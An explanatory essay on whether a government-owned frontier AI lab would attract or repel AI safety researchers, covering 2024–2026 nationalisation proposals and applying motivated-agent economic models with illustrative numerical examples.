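# Would a state-owned AI lab attract or repel safety researchers?

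## The question and the forms a state lab could take

A state lab is a government-owned developer of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The United States and Britain have none. Their frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are private labs owned by investors, founders or a nonprofit. Since 2024, some American officials, politicians and commentators have proposed that the government buy into these companies, take them over or set up its own project. Any such plan would need staff, including researchers who work on making AI safe. Public ownership might attract these researchers because it could relieve commercial pressure, but it might also repel them if it brings lower pay, secrecy or military aims.

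A researcher at a private lab may receive an offer from a state lab, which she has to act to accept, or she may learn that the government is about to nationalise her employer, in which case she will work for the state unless she acts to leave. In both cases she weighs the state lab against her outside option, the value to her of the best alternative job. That value includes pay and mission, the features of an employer's work that make staff care about its success apart from their pay.

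### Who the safety researchers are

A safety researcher is a technical researcher whose main work is to find, measure or reduce serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some test new models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Others study how models work internally (interpretability), look for ways to train models not to deceive their users, or design safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its developer. Much of this research benefits from access to the newest models before release, which gives researchers a strong professional reason to work inside a frontier developer, whoever owns it.

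Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, and estimates of their number differ. By one rough count, about 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety at 68 organisations in September 2025, compared with about 300 people in 2022. The count covers organisations known for safety work, so it misses many academics and engineers who do similar research under another name. Its figures for individual employers, which are partly guesswork, are 50 researchers at the AI Security Institute (a British government body that tests models but does not develop them), 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

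Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, defined safety work at the companies more broadly and still found few people doing it. She reportedly counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four labs, or 3.4 percent of their workforce, with around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. OpenAI's safety staff therefore number 15 or around 200, depending on who counts and how. The largest single employer of safety researchers is already a government under the narrow definition, but a private company under the broad one.

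Either way, the pool is small. A state lab with a safety team of a hundred would need the equivalent of about a sixth of the researchers counted in 2025. Beginners would be easier to recruit, since training fellowships in AI safety expect to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. But employers struggle to find experienced researchers who can work without supervision and guide junior colleagues. Many of these senior researchers already have jobs that suit them, so whether a state lab would attract or repel people matters most for this group.

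### Agency, contractor-operated lab, nationalised company

Government ownership can take several legal forms, and a researcher would face a different comparison under each.

In a government agency, researchers are officials, subject to public pay scales and hiring rules and often to security clearance. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders propose something close to this in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They want the government to turn the two companies into public agencies if investors lose faith in them. They would bring salaries into line with the civil service, and they accept that employees who dislike the new terms can leave. In exchange, they offer staff a return to the purpose for which both companies say they exist, the safe development of AI in the public interest. A researcher with an agency offer would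 usually have a better-paid alternative, so the agency's mission alone would have to make up for the lower salary.

A contractor-operated lab is owned by the government but run by a university or company, which employs the staff outside the civil service. Most of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, including Los Alamos, work this way. The operator has more freedom to pay market salaries, so the lab relies less on its mission to attract staff. A university operator can also help researchers keep up academic ties, which makes it easier to move to another job later; scientists whose results are all secret have little to show their next employer. Schneier and Sanders name the national labs as their model for the research side of the nationalised companies. But a lab on that model need not pay civil-service salaries, so their plan leaves open which of the two forms they would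 choose, and the choice matters a good deal for recruitment.

A nationalised company keeps its people, code and computers but changes its owner. Researchers who don't want to work for the state can't keep their old jobs on the old terms, so they would have to face the disruption of moving to another private lab, a university or a different industry. Many also hold shares in their employer, and the terms of the takeover would determine what those shares are worth and whether staff have to stay to collect the money. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, predicts that a direct takeover in the United States would raise questions that could not be settled quickly, including ones about compensation, governance, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law. Rival employers could recruit researchers during the delay.

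A government can also buy a minority of a lab's shares, as Washington has done with the chipmaker Intel, or regulate the lab heavily. Neither creates a state lab, because private owners still control the company. The Cairo Review describes a gradual path as the most likely one for America. Labs would first report more to the government, then need its permission for certain deployments, then take on classified work with cleared staff, all under private ownership. Nationalisation would come only after a crisis or after the milder measures had failed. Researchers could thus face secrecy and military customers at a lab that is still privately owned, and some might leave before any change of owner.

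### With rivals or without them

The same state lab would look quite different to a recruit depending on whether private labs may still build frontier models.

If the state lab competes with private labs, a safety researcher can get access to frontier models at either. The state lab then has to attract her with aims closer to her own, better pay, or computing power and information that private labs lack. If she joins and regrets it, she can return to a private lab.

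In the other setting, the state lab is the only lawful frontier developer. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how this could happen in the United States without formal nationalisation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work.) Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make companies accept national defence contracts and can control the distribution of the materials those contracts need. A president might use the Act to direct so much of the country's computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that it is disputed whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

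A researcher who wants to work on the newest systems then has much worse alternatives to the state lab. She could still study older or openly released models at a university or nonprofit, go abroad, or leave the field. A state lab in this position might fill its safety posts even on poor terms, so filling them would be weak evidence that researchers liked working there. A financial crash could have a similar effect without a ban. Schneier and Sanders's plan assumes that the private business has failed, and they doubt that any surviving labs could keep paying today's salaries.

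Some safety researchers would refuse even so, because they think such a project would make matters worse. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, examine a "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. They rate the danger of losing control of AI as high under a national project as under lightly regulated private development. They expect the project to lower the risk of misuse, since fewer people would hold the technology, but to raise the risks of war and of a lasting bad political order. They prefer an international halt. A researcher who shares this view could find both private and state labs unacceptable, and so would not join the state lab even if no private lab were available.

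### Joining, staying and speaking up

Talk of a state lab "attracting talent" runs together outcomes that need separate evidence.

One part of the question is who joins. This includes how many people apply, how able they are, how they view risk and whether they accept offers. A state lab could attract many applicants and still fail to hire the thirty people it most wanted.

Colleagues, unfinished work, a visa or unvested shares can keep people in jobs they would never have applied for, so researchers could be quite unhappy after a takeover even if few leave in the first year. Who leaves can also matter more than how many, since researchers with the best outside options can go first. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalised lab in China, where the state has far more power over companies than in the United States, could fall behind if it lost its best researchers, even with privileged access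 to state computing power. This is a judgment about incentives, and the analysis cites no case of it happening.

How hard and how candidly people work once they are inside also matters, especially for safety staff, because their most useful product is often bad news. A manager can count finished test reports, but cannot easily tell whether the tester looked hard for a flaw or stopped at the first reassuring result. Hastings-Woodhouse, who drew on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, points out that technical teams would be the first to know of a dangerous capability in a government project. She recommends a formal channel for dissent, in which a surrogate speaks for a worried employee who can stay anonymous. She also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers and a way for technical staff to trigger an emergency pause. These measures would matter most where the state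 lab has no lawful rival, because an employee who objects there cannot threaten to join a competitor, and resigning would end her access to the frontier altogether.

### Proposals since 2024

The idea of a central project had official backing in Washington before the recent quarrels over AI companies. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that in its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. She takes no side on whether the government should centralise development, but considers how to limit the damage if it does. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher called a national project unacceptably dangerous.

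In 2026 attention moved to the companies themselves. Early in the year Anthropic and the Department of War (the Pentagon) clashed over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models, and the dispute brought state control to wider public attention. On 5 June President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), one plan would have OpenAI donate shares to a public wealth fund; Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic did not take part. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as early contingency planning.

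The plans quickly drew opposition. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer described them as the latest in a long line of calls for political control that have greeted each new information technology. In *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (Techdirt, 2026), Mike Masnick accused Republicans of hypocrisy for embracing state shareholdings after years of calling Democrats socialists.

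Calls for full public ownership continued into the autumn. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likened AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, used the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power corporation created in the 1930s, as a model. Kim also reported proposals for "golden shares", which would give a government a veto when public safety is at stake without making it the owner.

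In October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described to his staff several ways control over advanced AI might develop, according to Inc. Russia, which cites a report in the American publication The Information. In one of them, the large labs merge into a single organisation, or work under its direction, on the model of the European physics laboratory CERN. The organisation would supply AI models to its member countries. This account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources.

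None of this amounts to a decision to build or seize a lab. The Cairo Review judged in mid-2026 that the United States was not close to formal nationalisation.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on 4 October 2026 is a US federal task force, not a state lab, though its name could suggest one. "Super intelligence" is the term his administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The task force coordinates federal AI policy and reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of its three vice chairs is Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that oversees federal hiring.

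According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the reported charter gives the Force 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation. The Force is also to consider whether the law should require labs to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. At their first meeting, in mid-October, the members asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", which implies supervising private labs (television interview quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026).

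The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it will coordinate prosecutions and civil cases and represent the department in dealings with Clayton's group. The Pentagon also renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office that month, though ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* says the office's existing programmes and dealings with companies continue as before. Clayton's group is due to give the president its recommendations in February 2027, and none of the topics reported from its charter concerns public ownership of a lab.

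## Theory: how a shared mission substitutes for pay

A state-owned frontier lab might be unable to match private labs' pay, and would then have to rely on its mission to make up the difference. Economists use the term "motivated agent" for a worker who gains something beyond money from the success of a mission she shares. She may accept a lower salary for work she believes in. The pay she gives up is a compensating differential, a difference in pay that offsets an attractive or unattractive feature of a job. In the model in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005), a shared mission can make people work harder as well as accept lower pay, and a change of mission can undo both effects.

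### The model

One employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses her effort, e, a number between 0 and 1 that equals the probability of success. Effort lowers her utility by e²/2, so each extra unit is harder than the last. The employer sees whether the project succeeded but not how hard she tried, so her pay can depend on success but not on effort.

If the project succeeds, the outcome is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, both measured in units of money, and the employer pays her a bonus, b. Neither gets anything if it fails. The paper also includes a fixed wage, which the employer sets at the minimum allowed, zero here, because it doesn't encourage effort.

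The worker's expected payoff is e(b + θ) − e²/2. She raises her effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens at

e = b + θ.

At that level of effort, her payoff is (b + θ)²/2 and the employer's is e(π − b). A unit of θ raises her effort as much as a unit of bonus does, but the employer doesn't have to pay for it.

The size of the bonus depends on her outside option, worth u. If u is low, she would take the job anyway, and the employer simply picks the bonus that leaves it with the most. A higher bonus makes success more likely but gives away more of the gain. The best compromise is

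b = max(0, (π − θ)/2),

so a worker who cares about success more than her employer does gets no bonus at all.

If u is high, this bonus would not be enough to hire her. The employer has to raise it until her payoff, (b + θ)²/2, equals u, which gives

b = √(2u) − θ.

Her effort is then √(2u), however much she cares about the mission. In this case a shared mission saves the employer money but doesn't make the worker work harder or leave her better off. Ghatak (2026), in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, describes the bonus as taxing away her payoff from the mission, so she ends up with exactly u whether she loves the work or is indifferent to it.

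### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from data on any lab. Suppose a state lab values success at π = 0.45. A safety researcher values it at θ = 0.5 if the lab's mission matches hers and at θ = 0.1 if it does not. Her outside option is a purely commercial lab that values success at 0.6 and has to pay out all of it as a bonus, because employers are competing for scarce staff. Her effort there would be 0.6, and she would gain u = 0.6²/2 = 0.18.

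To hire her, the state lab needs b + θ to reach √0.36, or 0.6. With a matching mission, it pays a bonus of 0.1 and keeps 0.6 × (0.45 − 0.1) = 0.21. With a mismatched mission, it has to pay 0.5, which is more than the 0.45 that success is worth to it, and its payoff is 0.6 × (0.45 − 0.5) = −0.03. Even if it paid her the full 0.45, she would get only 0.55²/2, or about 0.15, and would stay where she was. In this example the lab breaks even when θ is 0.15, so it can hire her if she disagrees with parts of its mission, but not if she is nearly indifferent to it.

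The comparison changes if the researcher has no good alternative, as might happen if the state lab is the only lawful frontier developer. The matched researcher's effort is then 0.5 with no bonus, while the mismatched researcher's is only 0.275 with a bonus of 0.175.

| Situation (illustrative) | θ | Bonus | Effort | Researcher's payoff | Lab's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, outside option 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
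| Mismatched, outside option 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.18 | −0.03 (no hire) |
| Matched, no outside option | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Mismatched, no outside option | 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.275 | 0.038 | 0.076 |

A state lab without rivals can thus fill its posts with people who don't share its aims and still gain from each of them, but they put in less than half the effort they would if the lab had to compete for them. This is a serious problem for safety work, because managers would struggle to notice the missing effort.

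The last two rows also show that the researcher with the larger bonus works less. Besley and Ghatak predict this pattern across mission-oriented employers whose workers have similar outside options. A larger bonus would still make any given person work harder, but the employers that pay large bonuses are the ones whose staff don't share their aims. In *Incentives, Choice, and Accountability in the Provision of Public Services* (2003), an earlier paper for a policy audience, they called greater use of incentive pay in the public sector a symptom of poorly aligned missions. A state lab that had to offer private-sector bonuses might therefore have a poorly aligned mission, but it might just as well face rich competitors. If the commercial lab in the example came to value success at 0.8 instead of 0.6, the researcher's outside option would rise to 0.32, and even the matched state lab would have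 to triple its bonus to 0.3.

Many private labs also say that they have a safety mission, which weakens the state lab's position further. Suppose a private lab matches the researcher's mission equally well (θ = 0.5) and pays a bonus of 0.3. Her outside option is worth 0.8²/2 = 0.32, so the state lab has to pay 0.3 as well. The mission discount disappears because she doesn't give up any mission by staying where she is. A state lab can pay less only to the extent that its mission suits her better than the missions of other labs that would hire her.

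Civil-service pay rules that forbid bonuses widen the gap between a good match and a bad one. If an agency may pay only a flat salary, effort comes from θ alone. With the original outside option of 0.18, the matched researcher exerts effort of 0.5 for a salary of 0.055, which leaves the agency 0.17. The mismatched researcher exerts effort of 0.1 and needs a salary of 0.175, so the agency loses 0.13.

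Some evidence from hospitals fits the theory. Besley and Ghatak cite studies finding that American for-profit hospitals paid managers more in performance bonuses, relative to base salary, than nonprofit hospitals did. As managed care spread and competition grew, nonprofit hospitals tied top managers' pay more closely to economic performance, which is what the model predicts when commercial employers become more profitable. These studies examined managers' contracts but didn't measure whether managers who believed in the mission worked harder, and managing a hospital is quite different from AI research.

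### Sorting, and rival safety missions

Besley and Ghatak also ask who works for whom when employers have different missions. Their model has two kinds of mission-oriented employer, two kinds of worker who each prefer one of the missions, and a commercial sector where only money matters. A match is stable if no employer and worker could both do better by leaving their current partners for each other. They prove that in every stable match, workers are with employers of their own type.

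AI safety is a good example, because people who agree that it matters disagree about what it requires. Some researchers mainly want to prevent a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can't stop them. Others mainly want to prevent misuse by terrorists, criminals or hostile governments. Still others think the greatest danger is that a rival state will develop advanced AI first, so they consider helping their own country win the race to be safety work.

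Suppose a lab devoted to preventing loss of control employs a misuse researcher, while a lab devoted to preventing misuse employs a loss-of-control researcher. Each lab would earn more from the other's researcher if both researchers asked for the same payoff. The first lab will therefore keep its researcher only if the loss-of-control researcher asks for a higher payoff, and the second will keep its own only if the misuse researcher does. Both can't be true, so at least one lab will make the other's researcher an offer, and the arrangement will break down.

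On this reasoning, a state lab would attract some safety researchers and repel others, depending on its mission. A lab that kept its models secret and guarded could suit people who worry about misuse. If its government had told it to outrun China, the same lab could put off people who think racing makes a loss of control more likely. Barnett and Scher also separate these risks, judging that a national project would reduce misuse but not the danger of losing control. A state lab could therefore hire many safety researchers but none from one of these groups, and a total count wouldn't show the gap.

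In the basic model, θ is never below zero, so workers can be indifferent to a mission but not opposed to it. Some safety researchers think a successful race would be a disaster. For them θ would be negative, and the lab in the example would have to pay a bonus above 0.6 just to offset their objection. Others who disagree with the mission might join to restrain the project from inside. The model doesn't describe them well, since workers in it want their project to succeed. Besley and Ghatak distinguish people who enjoy contributing to a good cause from people who care only that the good gets done, whoever does it. A researcher who cares only about the outcome might turn down a lab she admires because it could easily hire someone just as good, and join one she distrusts because her presence would make more difference there.

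A lab can also compromise on its mission to please its staff. Besley and Ghatak model missions as points on a line from 0 to 1, where each side loses more the further the mission is from its own ideal. If the employer can write the mission into a contract, and success matters more to it than to the worker, it does best by choosing a mission halfway between the two ideals. The worker then needs a smaller bonus and works harder than she would under the employer's preferred mission. Hiring someone who already shares the employer's ideal is still better than compromising.

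Besley and Ghatak extend this argument to a whole sector, using schools as their example. If the government imposes one middling curriculum on every school, all teachers work under a mission that doesn't quite match their own. If schools can choose their own curricula, teachers sort themselves by mission and work harder in every school. A single national AI lab would resemble the schools with the imposed curriculum, whereas a state lab operating alongside private labs could add a mission that no company offers. But Besley and Ghatak concede that some missions may do nothing for the public good, and this matters more for AI than for schools. If enthusiasts for racing work very hard at a lab devoted to racing, the sector is efficient in the model's sense but could still be dangerous.

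A government may also lack a single mission to offer. Public services usually answer to several principals, meaning people or bodies with authority over the work, and Besley and Ghatak explain how these can undercut each other. Each rewards the tasks it cares about and discourages effort on the rest, which leaves the worker with weak incentives overall. A state lab might answer to a president who wants speed, a defence department that wants weapons, and legislators who want to avoid a scandal, so its safety staff would have trouble saying which mission they had joined.

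### When a new government changes the mission

A matched researcher joins the state lab for a bonus of 0.1, as in the example. Then a newly elected government changes the lab's mission, and her θ falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Public pay scales change slowly, so the bonus stays at 0.1. Her effort drops from 0.6 to 0.2, and her payoff from 0.18 to 0.2²/2 = 0.02. Since she can get 0.18 elsewhere, she leaves. To keep her, the lab would have to raise the bonus to 0.5, which is more than success is worth to the lab.

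She leaves so quickly because the model assumes that she loses nothing by changing jobs. Suppose instead that moving would lower her payoff by 0.1, perhaps because she would lose a visa or unvested shares. She now stays as long as her payoff at the lab is at least 0.08, so θ can fall as far as 0.3 without her leaving. At that point she still works there, but her effort has dropped from 0.6 to 0.4. A government that tracked only resignations would miss this drop and conclude that its new policy had done no harm.

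Fear of such a change also makes recruitment more expensive. If the researcher thought there was an even chance that the mission would change after she joined, and that she would be unable to leave, she would want a bonus of about 0.27 instead of 0.1 to sign. The lab's expected payoff would fall from 0.21 to about 0.10, even though its mission when it hired her was exactly the one she wanted. Any employer can undergo mission drift, a change in what it pursues after its staff have joined. The next section covers whether some forms of ownership make a promise not to drift easier to believe.

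Besley and Ghatak warn that public bureaucracies "may easily become demotivated in the event of a regime change", since politicians can impose new policies on them. They expect the damage to fade as staff who dislike the new mission leave and people who like it arrive. They also see a case for letting officials change with the government, because each new administration would then bring in people who share its aims. On a safety team, replacements who agree with the new mission may work harder at it, but a lab that replaces its safety experts after each election loses their knowledge of its systems. The model does not account for this loss, since it treats all workers as equally able.

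Besley and Ghatak interpret recent British history in the same way. In their account, Margaret Thatcher's attempts to change the public sector's mission lowered motivation there in the 1980s, but high unemployment meant that this had little effect on how the state paid its staff. When private jobs became plentiful again in the 1990s, the public sector turned to incentive schemes like those of private firms. This is an interpretation after the fact, not a test of the model. If it is right, a change of mission would quickly affect a state AI lab, because experienced AI researchers, like workers in the 1990s, have plenty of other offers.

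Matching on mission also makes organisations slow to change. In the worked example, the lab's payoff depends on the sum of π and θ. Suppose that taking on a military customer would raise the value of success to the lab from 0.45 to 0.55, but lower it for the researcher from 0.5 to 0.3. The sum would fall from 0.95 to 0.85, and the lab's payoff from 0.21 to 0.15, because it would have to give her a larger bonus to keep her. The lab would therefore do better to refuse the customer, whereas a commercial lab whose workers cared only about money would accept. Besley and Ghatak offer this as a reason why public bureaucracies often resist innovations that make financial sense. People who fear reckless development may welcome such resistance, but it would be just as strong against useful changes that the staff disliked, such as automating tests they were proud of doing by hand.

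### "Mission-oriented" does not mean "public"

The two sectors in Besley and Ghatak's model differ in what people care about, and they explicitly set aside the question of public versus private ownership. In their example, a government-owned car factory has the same organisational problems as General Motors or Ford. Universities have goals other than profit whether they are public or private, and a company such as the Body Shop can attract staff through its values.

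The 2003 paper by Besley and Ghatak applies this to an individual worker. A nurse who believes that nursing is an important social service should not care whether a public or a private hospital employs her, unless this affects how much good she can do. A safety researcher could reason in the same way. If a state lab would not give her more time for testing, or more power to delay a release, than her present employer does, public ownership alone would not raise θ.

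Government funding can change an organisation's mission even if its owner stays the same. Besley and Ghatak compare a government that funds private organisations to a donor with its own preferences. If the government's conditions pull an organisation away from what its staff believe in, the staff become less motivated and the organisation less productive. From this theory, they conjecture that government-funded organisations are less efficient, on average, than those living off an endowment. If they are right, a private lab could lose some of its researchers over military contracts before any state takeover.

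### Hidden motives and unequal ability

The model assumes that an employer can see which mission each worker prefers. A real lab has to judge this partly from applications, and applicants can claim to share its mission whether or not they do.

Low pay might help screen applicants. With a bonus of 0.1, the mismatched researcher in the example would get only 0.02 from the state lab and would not apply, while the matched one would accept. The British social scientist Richard Titmuss made a similar argument about blood donation. According to IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, he feared that payment would attract donors who needed the money and were more likely to carry diseases such as hepatitis, while deterring those who gave out of altruism. A more recent model in *Incentives, Self-Selection, and Coordination of Motivated Agents* predicts that a team that lowers the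 rewards for selfish effort will attract motivated people and help them find each other, which matters when they are more productive together.

But a single low pay scale also screens out committed researchers with good alternatives, leaving the lab with those whose prospects are ordinary. Take a researcher who fully shares the state lab's mission but whose reputation is worth 0.25 to her elsewhere. She needs a bonus of about 0.21, so she turns down the offer of 0.1. The lab would still gain from hiring her at a higher bonus, and would offer one if it could recognise her and its rules allowed it.

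Besley and Ghatak avoid this problem by assuming that all workers are equally able. Ghatak lists it among the open questions: when an employer can observe neither ability nor motivation, it is hard to select people who have both. Screening can fail even when workers are equally able. In *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, Besley and Ghatak (2016) report that if people work in teams and the employer can't observe motivation or effort, no set of contracts will lead motivated and unmotivated workers to choose different jobs. A likely reason is that someone who cares only about money also benefits from colleagues who work hard for the cause. Safety research at a large lab is mostly teamwork, so accepting a modest salary there is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems.

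### Work that is hard to measure

In the basic model, the employer knows whether the project succeeded. In safety work the employer often doesn't, because a test report that finds no problems can mean either that the AI system is safe or that the tests missed a flaw.

Ghatak sets out a version of the model in which the employer's information about success is correct only with probability q. Effort becomes

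e = b(2q − 1) + θ.

When q is 1, this is the original formula. When q is 0.5, the information is no better than a coin toss, and the bonus has no effect. If q is 0.75 and the bonuses are those of the first example, the matched researcher's effort falls from 0.6 to 0.55. The mismatched researcher's effort falls further, from 0.6 to 0.35, because more of it depends on her large bonus.

Bonuses can also misdirect effort. Ghatak describes a worker with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. A bonus on the measurable task leaves her effort on the other at θ if the tasks don't compete for her time, and reduces it if they do. A lab that paid researchers per finished test would get more finished tests, but perhaps fewer hours spent on strange results that fit no test. Someone who believes in the mission does some of the unmeasured work anyway, so mission match probably matters more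 for safety researchers than for engineers whose output a manager can check. A state lab that replaced committed safety staff with well-paid but indifferent ones would therefore lose more than the basic example suggests.

### Researchers with money of their own

Besley and Ghatak's model assumes that the worker has no savings, which rules out two solutions to the incentive problem. A wealthy worker could give her employer a deposit and forfeit it if the project failed, or she could buy the project outright and keep all the proceeds. *Solving Agency Problems* (Besley and Ghatak, 2014) describes both. In the worked example, a matched researcher who bore the full consequences of her work would put in effort of 0.95, equal to the whole joint value of success, and the lab would not need to design a bonus. The mission would still affect effort, since a mismatched researcher would put in only 0.55,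 but it would no longer substitute for incentive pay.

Some senior AI researchers hold valuable shares, so the assumption that workers have no wealth fits them badly. The remedies also fit them badly. An employer could keep a researcher's deposit by falsely claiming that the work had failed. Nobody can sell a researcher the benefits of preventing a disaster, because those benefits go to the public.

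Wealth probably has a more important effect, which the model leaves out because it treats every unit of money as equally valuable. A researcher who already has enough to live on may care little about another large bonus. If so, the mission would count for more in her choice of employer, and a low government salary would be less of an obstacle than the example implies. Her savings would let her resign sooner if the lab's mission changed.

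### Motivation that pay can erode

In the 2005 model, the worker's motivation, θ, is a fixed number that a bonus does not change. Other economists think pay can crowd out motivation, so that part of the bonus is wasted or the worker even tries less hard than before.

One explanation is that workers may infer bad news from a large bonus. In Bénabou and Tirole (2003), *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, the employer knows more than the worker about the task or the worker's ability. The worker may therefore take a large reward as a sign that the work is unpleasant or that the employer doubts her. Rewards then have only a weak effect in the short run and a harmful one in the long run. A safety researcher who received an enormous offer from a secret government project might well suspect that something was wrong with the job.

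Another explanation is reputation. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, argue that people do good deeds partly to think well of themselves and to have others think well of them. A reward takes away some of the credit because it makes it unclear whether someone acted from conviction or for money. On this account, a modest salary helps a state lab, since a researcher who takes a pay cut to join can't easily be accused of selling out. This advantage depends on her colleagues seeing the lab as a good cause, and if they think it is building weapons, a lower salary won't protect her reputation.

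In the worked example, suppose each unit of bonus reduces θ by half a unit. To bring the matched researcher up to her outside option, the lab would have to pay 0.2 instead of 0.1, and its payoff would fall from 0.21 to 0.15. If each unit of bonus reduced θ by more than one unit, raising the bonus would reduce effort. The theory allows either case, and only evidence can show how strong the effect is among researchers of this kind.

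Employers can also build motivation. Ghatak and Wahhaj (2025), in *Motivational investments and financial incentives*, consider an employer that can spend money on "guilt", which makes it more painful for a worker to fall short of an expected level of effort, or on "inspiration", which makes effort less burdensome. Cabrales and Hauk model a sense of purpose that accumulates as the firm invests in it. Combined with the effort workers put into socialising, purpose makes jobs more meaningful and workers more productive. The firm invests in it only to the extent that this raises profits. A state lab would not face that limit, though it would have to stay within its budget and satisfy the politicians who oversee it.

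If workers pick up their values at work, as Besley and Ghatak assume in *Evolution of Motivation*, the people already at a lab matter a great deal. Ghatak summarises a 2025 model, built with Besley and Xu, in which newcomers arrive with no commitment to the mission and some acquire it from existing staff. The organisation tends towards a state in which either nearly everyone is motivated or nearly no one is. Keeping up the mission is worthwhile in the long run only if the share of motivated workers starts above a threshold.

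This makes the early departures especially important for a nationalised lab. In the 2005 model, a government that restored the original mission could expect suitable workers to return. In the later model, a lab that has lost most of its committed safety staff may have too few left to pass on their values, so restoring the mission might not bring back the old culture.

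## Theory: why ownership itself could matter to staff

Besley and Ghatak's nurse, who believes in nursing, should not care who owns her hospital unless the owner affects how much good she can do. Francois (2000) gave a reason why the owner might affect this in *'Public service motivation' as an argument for government provision*. He set out conditions under which staff who care about a service put in more effort for a government bureaucracy than for a profit-maximising firm. Economists call this effort, beyond what an employer can enforce, donated labour. A safety researcher donates labour when she spends an evening on a strange test result that her manager would never have asked about.

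### Who benefits from extra work

Suppose a private lab wants 100 hours of safety testing before it releases a model. A tester who thinks this is too little adds ten unpaid hours. The owners can then pay for only 90 hours and keep the savings, and the model gets no extra testing. A tester who foresees this won't work the extra hours. If the owners instead had a fixed testing budget and could not keep any unspent money, her ten hours would raise the total to 110.

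Francois later applied this argument to childcare, education and medical care in *Not-for-profit Provision of Public Services*. He argued that nonprofit status commits an employer not to turn its staff's extra effort into lower costs or higher profits.

The same logic applies to a worker who does too little. *Thanks for nothing?* (Ghatak and Mueller, 2010) models a worker who first decides whether to make an effort. Her manager sees the result and, if she has shirked, can rescue the project himself. She wants the project to succeed but doesn't mind who makes it succeed, so if she expects a rescue, she can shirk without harming the project.

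To illustrate the effect on pay, suppose effort costs the worker 1 and she values success at 0.8. A rescue costs the manager 2. Success brings in a profit of 3, and he values it at another 0.5 for its own sake. If he keeps all the profit, success is worth 3.5 to him, so he will always step in. The worker then gets her 0.8 whether she works or not. Only the fear of losing her job can make her work, so the job has to be worth at least 1 to her.

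Now suppose the law lets the manager keep only 40 percent of the profit. Success is worth 1.7 to him, which is less than a rescue costs, so he would let the project fail. Her effort now determines the outcome and brings her 0.8 directly, so the job has to be worth only another 0.2. Her employer can therefore pay her less and she will still do the work.

Ghatak and Mueller doubt that society gains from this. In their model, the project succeeds under either kind of owner, and nonprofit status mainly shifts the burden from the manager to the worker. They find that nonprofits do no better for society than for-profit firms where both are feasible, and can do worse if projects sometimes fail despite real effort. Suppose a careful researcher gets a safeguard working 80 percent of the time, and a manager who sees it fail can repair it 80 percent of the time. Together they succeed in 96 percent of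 cases. If the manager has committed to doing nothing, they succeed in only 80 percent, in exchange for a little unpaid overtime from the researcher.

*Making a Difference* (Prendergast, 2019) describes the same tension in organisations that rely on donated money, time and effort. Donors want their contributions to matter, while the organisation wants to secure its most important goals. To keep donors motivated, it may carry out unimportant projects before important ones. A lab that managed its safety staff this way would leave its most important safeguards understaffed so that the researchers felt needed.

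Nonprofits in Ghatak and Mueller's model also depend on a surplus of motivated workers. Where such workers are scarce, for-profit firms hire them, because nonprofits require more of them. AI safety has many beginners and few experienced researchers, so a state lab might get donated effort from its junior staff while private labs hire away the senior ones.

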